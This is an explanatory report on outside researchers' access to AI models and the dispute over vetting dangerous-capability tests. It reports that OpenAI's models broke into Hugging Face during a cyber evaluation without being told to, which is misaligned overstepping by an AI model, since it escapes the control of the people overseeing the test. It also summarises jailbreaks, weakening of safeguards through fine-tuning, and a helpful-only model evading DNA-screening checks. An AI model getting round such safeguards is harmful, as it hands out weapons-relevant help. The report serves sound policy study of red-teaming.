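# Outside researcher access and the restriction of dangerous-capability testing of AI models

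## What outside testing of AI models involves, and where its supporters divide

Outside testing of an AI model is testing by people whom its developer neither employs nor directs. They include university researchers, non-profit organisations, security specialists and government institutes. Their tests range from checking a chatbot's medical advice for racial bias to measuring how much a model can help with laboratory work on dangerous viruses. Some testers are independent researchers with no arrangement with the developer. Others are external evaluators, organisations that a developer or regulator has accepted to test a model under agreed terms. Outside testing has broad support because without it only developers would assess their products. Its supporters disagree about tests involving weapons and serious cyberattacks, which may themselves be hazardous.

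### Two tests

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public. By late February Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) had published an independent test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 patient cases and ran each in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to care. Race and sex made no statistically significant difference across the 960 responses, but the study was too small to rule out a difference. The data were consistent with anything from 8 percentage points less undertriage (advice that is not urgent enough) for Black patients to 14 points more. More alarmingly, the product recommended a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department in 33 of 64 responses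 to clear emergencies. Those 64 responses came from only two medical scenarios, and one of them, an asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, so the error rate for emergencies in general remains unknown.

The test required nothing from OpenAI beyond a product that anyone could use. Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, needed even less. They typed the symptoms of an invented John and an invented Jane into three public websites, without opening accounts, after checking that the terms of use allowed manual testing. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management*, ran some of their 17 models on local hardware, which is possible with open-weight models because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386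 comparisons between patient groups remained significant after statistical correction. By contrast, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues of nine models and 1.7 million outputs, in which recommendations did differ by patient group. Answering such questions takes many testers with different methods. The risk from these tests is mostly to the reputations of the companies audited, and Khan and Paasche-Orlow judged that the public interest outweighed it.

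SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how the organisation, which evaluates biological risks from AI, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it to a limited set of customers on June 26, 2026. One test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions on practical laboratory virology, with a focus on troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio's specialists also questioned the model by hand. The model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, but the specialists found that its lapses of judgement still left work for a human.

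For this, OpenAI had to provide a model that the public could not yet use, switch off the filters that block hazardous biology questions, and supply a version that no longer refused such questions. The risks were also greater. SecureBio reports that answers occasionally contained potentially hazardous information, so its records of the conversations needed protection. The unrestricted version could also be misused. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious evaluator who uses such a version to help with a cyberattack.

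### Capabilities, safeguards and access

Both tests might be called red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or behave harmfully. The term comes from security, where a red team is a group authorized to imitate an attacker (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). AI researchers broadened the term to cover flaws of every kind and testers who may not have permission.

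A dangerous-capability evaluation tests more narrowly whether a model can materially help with severe harm, such as a biological, chemical or cyber attack. It measures uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other sources. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift, even if the information is alarming. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* measured uplift from GPT-4, and gave its expert participants a research-only version that answered risky biology questions directly.

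Such versions exist because developers restrict models in two ways. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run filters, which are separate classifiers that screen questions or answers. A helpful-only model has its trained refusals largely removed, and evaluators normally use it with the filters off. Turning off the filters alone can leave gaps in an evaluation, as SecureBio's test of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, shows. SecureBio had access from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filters off but the refusals in place, and three specialists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model. In two of the specialists' fields, refusals made it hard to establish the full extent of the model's knowledge. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the version meant for release refused a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, while the helpful-only version usually succeeded,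 using a known method that SecureBio considered inconvenient in practice.

Evaluators have to test safeguards separately from capability, on a model with its safeguards on. After the limited release, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the same high-risk prompts. Capability tests alone would miss this weakness, but an evaluator who tested only the finished product could mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

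Testers also differ in how far they can see into a model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took three depths of access from software testing:

| Depth | What the tester can do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs | Enough for bias audits and question-and-answer tests |
| Grey-box | See some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | Better estimates of how often a rare answer will occur |
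| White-box | Inspect the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it | Searches for abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out |

They also included "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results. They argue for deeper access because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so a tester who sees only outputs will miss unusual failures. Researchers define the categories differently. Casper and colleagues count retraining as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues allow some of it under grey-box access.

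Shallower access can still be more dangerous than deeper access. Charnock and colleagues rightly class a conversation with a helpful-only model as black-box access, since the tester sees only outputs, but those outputs may be far more hazardous than the internal data of a well-guarded model. White-box access carries the risks of both exposed internal data and hazardous outputs, because a person who can retrain a model may be able to remove its refusals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can already retrain it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

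Anyone with an account can test a model after its release, and these tests examine the version people actually use. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester limited to the public product has to deal with usage limits as well as safeguards. Testing before release requires the developer's invitation, but it is the only kind that can stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. The developer may still change the model between the test and the launch. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists two outside biology evaluators, SecureBio and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models for national security risks. It also lists a biology bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws.

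### Common ground

Two research communities press for outside testing. One studies harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, bad mental-health advice and non-consensual sexual images. The other studies rarer and larger dangers, such as engineered pandemics and models that escape human control. They distrust developers' self-assessment about equally. Longpre and colleagues cite a statement in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and about a dozen civil-society groups objected to companies setting and marking their own homework. The 2024 paper on black-box access, whose authors include staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and of the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, makes the technical case for deeper scrutiny, and Longpre and colleagues rely on it. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy describes significant limits on outside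 evaluators' access. The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims but adds that they are not the only way to do so.

The best evidence of a coalition is the author list of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a paper that proposes common rules for reporting flaws in AI systems. Its 34 authors came from 24 organisations, which Longpre and Appel name in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The organisations include GovAI, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends free expression, and Humane Intelligence, which runs a platform for reporting flaws. They also include the security companies HackerOne and Bugcrowd, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and two large developers, Google and Microsoft.

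An author's signature does not commit their employer. The list also includes no specialist biosecurity organisation and neither of the government testing institutes, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The agreement therefore covers how to report a flaw and how to protect the person who reports it, but the people who run tests on dangerous pathogens were largely absent from it.

### Who stands where

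The clearest advocates of wide access are the academics who wrote the 2024 safe-harbor paper, many of them at MIT, Princeton and Stanford, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which published their case. They ask developers for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Researchers would not need approval beforehand, and their good faith would be checked afterwards if a dispute arose.

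Biosecurity organisations tend to favour vetting, which means checking a person's or organisation's identity, purpose and security before granting access. The Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins University asked the US government to develop guidelines for responsible access to biological AI models with worrying capabilities, and to withhold highly sensitive biological data from release while still allowing legitimate research. According to a September 2026 Irish Times report, *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all run programmes that vet users before giving them advanced capabilities. Another option is for the state to do the most sensitive testing itself, through bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI.

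Several groups fit neither camp. People affiliated with GovAI helped write the flaw-reporting proposals, but a different GovAI researcher, Aidan Homewood, co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, which proposes reserving the deepest access for evaluators working under technical, legal and physical safeguards. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch featured speakers from SecureBio, the think tank RAND and the evaluation group METR, represents organisations that already have some access and want better terms. SecureBio itself asks developers for versions of their models without filters or safety training and gives them no right to conceal unfavourable results. Its position on independence from developers resembles the Knight Institute's, but it differs on publication because it withholds whatever it judges hazardous.

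The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Few advocates of openness want everyone to have access to helpful-only models. The 2024 safe-harbor proposal covers publicly released systems, and Longpre and Appel would delay publication of sensitive flaws. However, Longpre and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that rigorous work often requires the "base" model, the version from before safety training, which is close to an unrestricted one. Few advocates of restriction object to open testing for bias or privacy. Their arguments concern pandemics and major attacks, and would not have justified blocking the test of ChatGPT Health.

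Supporters still disagree about a middle case, in which an unvetted researcher with an ordinary account tries to get weapons advice out of a public chatbot to see whether its safeguards hold. The safe harbor would protect this researcher, because it is meant to cover every kind of output that a company's terms prohibit. Someone who favours prior vetting would want to know who the researcher is first.

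### The three disputed questions

The most basic disagreement is over whether testing itself spreads danger. A successful test produces transcripts and methods that others could copy. Participants in a discussion summarised by UK AISI saw a tension between being open about methods and limiting the replication of concerning capabilities, though they thought it less relevant to harmless ones. Advocates of openness reply that attackers are probing public models anyway, so rules that deter honest researchers leave attackers better informed than the researchers. The answer depends heavily on uplift, or how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, which is hard to measure in biology. Steph Guerra of RAND told the newspaper that nobody can test the whole path to a weapon, because that would mean letting someone build one. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in the same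 article that scientists do not agree on how great the risk is.

A second dispute is over who can be trusted to choose the testers. Developers mostly choose them now, and they have a stake in the results. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that personal connections help people get into OpenAI's access programmes. That evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it is better evidence that researchers suspect favouritism than that favouritism occurs. But developers have a conflict of interest whether or not any of them has abused it. The paper proposes letting trusted universities or non-profits authorise researchers' accounts, which concedes that someone may still have to choose. Governments could do it instead, though they also have an interest in what a model can do.

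Finally, the two sides disagree about whether vetted testers are safer. Charnock and colleagues consider a leak by an outside evaluator unlikely and expect safeguards used in other industries, such as staff screening and temporary accounts, to contain the risk. They argue by analogy and give no data on how often vetted AI evaluators have leaked or misused anything. Vetting also examines people and institutions, but some failures start with the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation without being told to by a human, and The Irish Times reports that the incident increased worries about what might follow in biology.

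## The case for wide access without prior vetting

Supporters of wide access believe that nobody should need a developer's permission to look for flaws in a model that the public already uses. Their main text is the safe-harbor paper that 23 researchers published on March 5, 2024, together with an open letter to AI companies. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a US science-policy organisation. According to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), the signatories asked companies to promise legal protection to good-faith researchers and to let independent reviewers assess applications for research access, so that companies do not pick their own evaluators.

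Longpre and colleagues point out that ChatGPT alone had more than 100 million weekly users, and they doubt that any company's own safety team is large or varied enough to represent so many people. Outsiders had already found serious flaws in released models. Zheng-Xin Yong, one of Longpre's co-authors, and two colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards by using languages with little training text. Qi and colleagues found that customers who retrain a model on their own examples can weaken its safeguards without meaning to. Shah and colleagues got GPT-4 to give instructions for making weapons and narcotics. So open research has tested the safeguards that are supposed to stop requests for weapons, as well as examining bias and privacy.

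The authors fear that AI companies will follow social media platforms, which used their terms of service to keep journalists and academics away from data. AI developers could do so more easily because a chatbot's answer is usually visible only to the person who asked, whereas other users can see a false post on a social network. The person asking also needs an account, which the developer can close.

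### Terms of service, suspensions and invitations

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. Breaking it also breaches the terms of service, so the developer can close the customer's account or sue. In 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited much of the research that the paper defends, including jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The companies wrote these rules to deter criminals but made no clear exception for researchers. The authors emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions and received no reply. In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the promise.

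Longpre and colleagues know of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot count the cases or judge whether a company had a good reason. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspended users can quickly lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten penalties for such research. This is good evidence that a company can punish an embarrassing finding, but the finding was about copyright, so it is weak evidence of how companies treat people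 who test for weapons advice.

A survey of seven developers' policies found a way to appeal a suspension at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they enforced their rules.

The paper's most relevant claim for dangerous capabilities is that uncertainty pushed researchers towards harmless problems. Researchers told the authors that they might study mild prompt attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of images and the use of software tools. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. If this is common, the rules discourage honest people from working on the risks that worry biosecurity specialists. The claim is one of the hardest to verify, and the evidence again comes from informal conversations. The authors acknowledge that these conversations left out anyone whom the rules had deterred altogether, so the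 problem may be worse than it appears. However, they also report that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly.

Companies offer authorised routes, such as invitations to test a model before release and programmes that give researchers extra access. The authors welcome these but do not think they can replace independent access. A company can favour people who share its outlook, and often does not tell applicants when it rejects them. A researcher who hears nothing then has to choose between waiting and breaking the terms of service.

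### The legal safe harbor

The proposed legal safe harbor is a public promise by the developer. It builds on vulnerability disclosure policies, which are the rules that software companies publish for outsiders who look for security flaws, and it would work as follows:

1. The developer publishes its rules and says which systems people may test.
2. A researcher tests those systems without asking anyone first. The researcher must not disrupt the service, destroy data or deliberately open other people's files.
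3. The researcher reports any flaw promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
4. In return, the developer does not sue. It treats the research as authorised under computer-crime law, makes no claim that the researcher illegally bypassed its technical protections, and waives any term of service that would forbid the work.
5. If someone else sues, the developer takes steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

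In a dispute, the researcher has to show in court that they followed the rules. The proposal's most important condition is that the developer must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. A company that can withdraw its promise whenever it dislikes a result gives critics little protection.

The promise is narrower than some descriptions of it suggest. The open letter and the March abstract use the word "indemnifying", which would normally mean covering researchers' losses. The authors' draft text for companies contains no such commitment, and the abstract of the conference version, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, uses "protecting" instead. The safe harbor covers only civil lawsuits, because a company cannot promise that the state will not prosecute. Producing some material, especially certain images, is a crime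 in some places whatever the purpose. The authors therefore want governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbors of their own.

### The technical safe harbor

Researchers can lose their accounts even if nobody sues them, so the authors also propose a technical safe harbor, under which developers would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. They acknowledge that the difficulty is telling researchers from attackers, and suggest two ways to do so.

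One proposal is to let trusted outsiders approve researchers in advance. Universities, government bodies or civil-society organisations would each hold access keys to the model and authorise their own people. The developer could trace misuse to an organisation's key, and that organisation would be responsible. The proposal suggests starting with the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a government-backed programme that shares computing and other resources with researchers and could help choose the partners. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for researchers using Meta's social media data. The proposal warns that the scheme would fail if developers accepted only a few partners or excluded the more critical ones.

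The other way is to review suspensions afterwards, through an appeals process with published criteria and preferably an independent reviewer.

An appendix to the paper outlines a mixture of the two. Researchers would register their names, affiliation, account key, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to explore before they begin. When the developer's systems flag an account, staff look for a registration. If they find none, they can suspend the account. Otherwise, they check whether a recognised institution supports the researcher, whether the flagged activity matches the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher can appeal, perhaps with a decision within 30 days, and the developer can ask the researcher's department whether it supports the work.

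This is a light form of vetting that checks identity, affiliation and purpose, but not whether the researcher can keep hazardous results secure. "Without prior vetting" therefore fits the legal safe harbor much better than the technical one. Southen, the paper's own example, is an independent artist listed among its authors without an institution, and might fail the appendix's affiliation test unless a recognised organisation agreed to vouch for the work.

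### Hazardous outputs and the people left out

Both safe harbors cover everything a usage policy prohibits, with no exception for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The authors name weapons of mass destruction among the risks that justify independent testing, so the breadth looks deliberate.

The proposal excludes researchers based on their conduct. They would lose protection if they broke the law, tested systems outside the agreed scope, violated privacy or published too early. The registration scheme would also leave unregistered and unaffiliated researchers open to suspension. The proposal does not require biological expertise, secure storage or a background check for work on pathogens.

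They argue that none of this would help criminals, because developers could still ban people who misuse a model and a criminal could not later claim protection in court. This is persuasive for the legal safe harbor, since a promise about lawsuits is unlikely to influence someone planning an attack. The argument is weaker for the technical safe harbor, because account suspensions hinder attackers, and someone who successfully posed as a researcher would avoid them. The registration scheme is meant to close this gap, but they claim only that it would probably exclude the vast majority of malicious users.

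The confidentiality rule also fits hazardous outputs badly. The draft commitments require a researcher to keep details private until the agreed period ends, and after that only if publishing them would be illegal. Publishing laboratory advice may be legal, in which case the researcher could release it after about 90 days. The authors note that disclosure policies typically set further criteria for the most dangerous exploits, but they do not draft any for biology. They believe the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse, but acknowledge that others may disagree and that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

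### US law on testing AI models

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is one of the two American laws that worry researchers most. It covers access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner has authorised, and it allows both lawsuits and criminal charges. Whether it covers manipulative prompts is a complicated question. Longpre and his co-authors take their examples of legal danger mainly from older disputes over security research. They also mention that OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright suit by The New York Times, alleged that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking.

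In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged". The policy covers people who test for a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. It binds prosecutors but does not stop a company from suing. It also may not cover much AI research, since a model that gives racially biased or dangerous advice may have no security flaw in the usual sense. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy brought clarity but does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

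The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Security researchers won one in an earlier round, and in June 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked for another to protect research into bias in generative AI. Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records a meeting at which the Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics supported his request and argued for widening it to cover research into trustworthiness in general. Shayne Longpre and Kevin Klyman, two of the safe-harbor authors, represented the academics.

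The request had support inside the government. The Justice Department favoured protection for research into bias, according to HackerOne (2025), and the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, supported enabling research into trustworthiness. The Librarian nevertheless refused the request in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommends an exemption only if the evidence shows that the conditions for one are more likely than not met, including that section 1201 itself harms lawful uses. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that the harm came instead from companies' control of their online platforms. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes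 Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on the research.

The ruling still helped researchers. According to Dark Reading's *Library of Congress Offers AI Legal Guidance to Researchers*, it established that several common techniques do not break section 1201, including prompt injection (feeding a model text that overrides its instructions), opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on the number of requests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed this reasoning in *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, but warned that other techniques might still be illegal and that computer-crime law still applied.

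The refusal supports the authors' view that legal protection is not enough. If the main obstacle is a company's power to close an account, a copyright exemption cannot remove it. The company or a legislature would have to limit that power.

Another round of the exemption review is under way. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports that the code-hosting site GitHub asked developers which issues to prioritise. Petitions closed on August 24, 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* groups the proposals into ten classes. That summary does not name the classes, so it is unclear whether anyone has again asked for an AI research exemption. The existing exemption for security research, which Blaze and Bellovin petitioned to renew, looks likely to continue, because the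 Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for medical-device repair.

### What developers have adopted

The 2024 survey is still the most systematic comparison of developers' promises. None of the seven developers offered outside researchers comprehensive protection, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* also stresses this.

| Developer | Protection for outside researchers in early 2024 |
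|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, plus "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" |
| Anthropic | Security research only, with Anthropic as sole judge of good faith |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only, with Meta as sole judge of good faith |
| Cohere | No legal promise, but adversarial testing allowed if researchers report prohibited outputs immediately |
| Google | None in the survey's table, although the paper's text suggests some protection for security research |
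| Inflection, Midjourney | None |

OpenAI broadened its promise in January 2024 after reading a draft of the paper, which is the clearest sign that the proposal influenced a developer. The paper describes the broadened promise as the closest to a full legal safe harbor, but its scope remained ambiguous. The survey separated security flaws from other flaws but did not sort protections by subject, so it does not show whether OpenAI's promise covered testing a model for advice on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

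Progress since then has come mostly from outside the large AI companies. HackerOne launched a standard promise for its clients on January 20, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* adapts the Justice Department's definition to cover any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in an AI system. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith researchers, and to waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent. The statement has no exclusion for biological, chemical or nuclear topics, but it requires researchers to work in a way designed to avoid any harm to the public. A company could argue that getting an AI system to produce weapons instructions violates this requirement.

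The statement provides a legal safe harbor but lacks most of the technical one, including an appeal against suspension and an independent reviewer. It applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A firm that builds a product on another developer's model can protect people who test the product, but it cannot promise them protection on the developer's behalf.

Neither the statement nor CyberScoop names an AI developer that has adopted it, and CyberScoop describes OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control. OpenAI vets the members of its red-team network, commissions their work and decides which of them to use. Members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also takes applications for a separate programme on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy protects people who test only to find a reportable vulnerability and do no more than they need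 to prove it. Researchers must not disclose a vulnerability to anyone else without "notice" from Anthropic, though the company says it wants only to coordinate the timing. These terms suit someone who has found a security flaw in a website better than someone who wants to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice, which may take thousands of prompts.

The open letter has therefore changed the debate more than it has changed the rules. ARVA, an alliance that works on AI flaws and helped write the letter, hopes that voluntary promises will gradually have an effect by giving companies practice in fixing the problems behind reports of harm.

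### Can dangerous knowledge be patched?

The proposals borrow heavily from software security, and a critic can object that the comparison fails on the most important point. When a researcher reports a software bug, the company repairs it. Attackers who later read about it gain little, because the method no longer works on repaired systems. If a researcher gets a chatbot to explain how to produce a dangerous virus, the developer can block the prompt that worked, but the explanation remains just as useful to anyone who has it.

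Longpre and colleagues do not answer this objection directly. Their nearest reply is that attackers are probing public models anyway. If the chatbot will explain the virus to anyone who asks in the right way, the information is already available, and banning the researcher would only keep the developer from hearing about it.

That is a good reply for a public model, and separating the prompt from the model's answer makes it stronger. The developer needs to know how the researcher got past the safeguard, and can repair that weakness much like a software bug, but nobody needs to publish the answer. A safe harbor that let researchers describe a repaired weakness but never release the hazardous content would meet much of the objection, although the 2024 draft has no such rule.

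The reply only partly answers the objection. It assumes that attackers would have found the same weakness, but includes no data on how often they do. A skilled researcher may discover a method that most attackers would have missed, and may store the results carelessly. The reply also fails for models that the public cannot use. A tester with access to a helpful-only or unreleased model may obtain answers that no attacker could yet get, so attackers' probing of public chatbots does not justify giving that tester access without vetting.

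## The case for limiting dangerous-capability tests to vetted people

Supporters of vetting object mainly to giving unvetted people helpful-only models, which are trained not to refuse requests. Dangerous-capability evaluations need these models because refusals would distort the results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, for example, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) counted every refusal as zero when they scored models on an expert-level virology task. But a helpful-only model also gives the evaluator the help that safeguards are meant to withhold.

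Developers already limit who gets that help. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2, which is broadly available, blocks most biology research tasks. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access. If a drug company has to be vetted before it can use Mythos, it would make little sense to give an unvetted person a version with no safeguards because they describe their work as testing.

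*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025) made an early and forceful version of the argument. It says the risk of a biological attack depends on how many people have the skills to carry one out, whether any of them wants to, and how much harm the weapon would do. A few hundred virologists from leading programmes have the skills, and none has wanted to start a pandemic. If chatbots gave the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, the commentary argues, the risk would grow by orders of magnitude. It therefore proposes default filters for anonymous users and vetting for researchers who need the filters removed. Its estimate of the added risk is much too confident, because it assumes that a person with a chatbot has a virologist's abilities. But the proposal needs only the weaker claim that some users would gain something dangerous.

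Supporters of vetting also worry about even a single failure, because nobody can recall a copied transcript or a spreading virus. If a thousand testers hold hazardous material, the danger depends less on how the average tester behaves than on the few who are careless or malicious, or who sincerely believe the world should see it.

### The unilateralist's curse

A person who sincerely believes an action is justified may take it even when most of their colleagues object. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of scientists who are working on an HIV vaccine and accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon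 become widely known.

The curse arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best, but the action happens too often because it takes only one person who overestimates its value. Suppose that the true value of publishing something is V*, which is negative because publication would do more harm than good. Each of N people estimates this value with an independent random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. The probability that a particular person wrongly judges publication to be worthwhile is

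p = 1 − F(−V*)

and the probability that at least one of the N people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. P is then about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

The last figure is evidence against relying on vetting alone, since cutting 1,000 testers to 20 barely helps if each of the 20 may publish whatever they think best. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act alone less often. They could share their reasoning, hold a vote or defer to an institution. They could also demand stronger grounds before acting. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should act only if the estimated value exceeds 1, rather than 0. Testers may not be able to share their evidence, since it may itself be the hazard. A small vetted group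 that decides together what to publish would fit the principle well, unlike a long list of approved testers with no common rule.

The curse also works in reverse when any one of several people can block an action, because the most pessimistic of them decides and too few worthwhile actions go ahead. A dangerous-capability evaluation that needed separate approval from a developer, a university and a government could easily be blocked this way, so a vetting scheme with many vetoes would prevent useful tests as well as harmful ones.

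Bostrom and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves, which is that people who acted alone have often done good. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. A critic builds on this concession in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues’ own answer, in their 2016 paper, is that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was useful. The curse is also worse when an action is irreversible, so Ellsberg is a poor model for a tester who has instructions for making a pathogen, though a good one for a tester whose findings embarrass a company.

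### Leaks and discoveries

The curse concerns deliberate choices, but accidents and thefts accumulate in the same way. In an example with invented numbers, every tester has a 0.1% chance of leaking something dangerous and a 0.3% chance of finding a particular flaw.

| Invented example | 20 testers | 1,000 testers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one leak | About 2% | About 63% |
| Chance that someone finds the flaw | About 6% | About 95% |

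A supporter of vetting would point to the first row and a supporter of wide access to the second. Both rows come from the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which by itself supports neither side. Going from 20 testers to 1,000 adds 61 percentage points to the chance of a leak and 89 to the chance of finding the flaw. If these are the only two things that matter, the larger group is better whenever the benefit of finding the flaw is more than about 70% of the harm a leak would do. When the flaw is racial bias in a medical chatbot, there is almost nothing harmful to leak, so wide access is clearly better. If a leak could help someone start a pandemic, the choice depends on whether finding the flaw would prevent something comparably bad.

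The example also assumes that all testers are alike, but vetting is meant to lower each person's chance of leaking and raise their chance of finding the flaw. If it cut the chance of a leak to 0.01% per person, the risk from 20 testers would fall to about 0.2%. To match the larger group's chance of finding the flaw, each of the 20 would need a 14% chance of finding it, which is 46 times the original rate. That is plausible if the flaw is a subtle error in virology that only specialists would notice, but much less plausible if the safeguard fails in a language none of them speaks.

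Another assumption is that testers succeed and fail independently. Twenty virologists with similar training may all miss the same thing, and one breach of a shared computer system may expose everyone's records. The example also gives everybody the same access. A person with an ordinary chatbot account has much less to leak than an evaluator with a helpful-only model, so we can't use the leak rate for one to estimate the other. Without reliable estimates of both rates, the calculation cannot settle the dispute.

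### Uplift in the laboratory

A leak matters only if the material would help an attacker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomised trial in a physical laboratory of whether AI helps novices. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

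The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome measure was whether a participant succeeded in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

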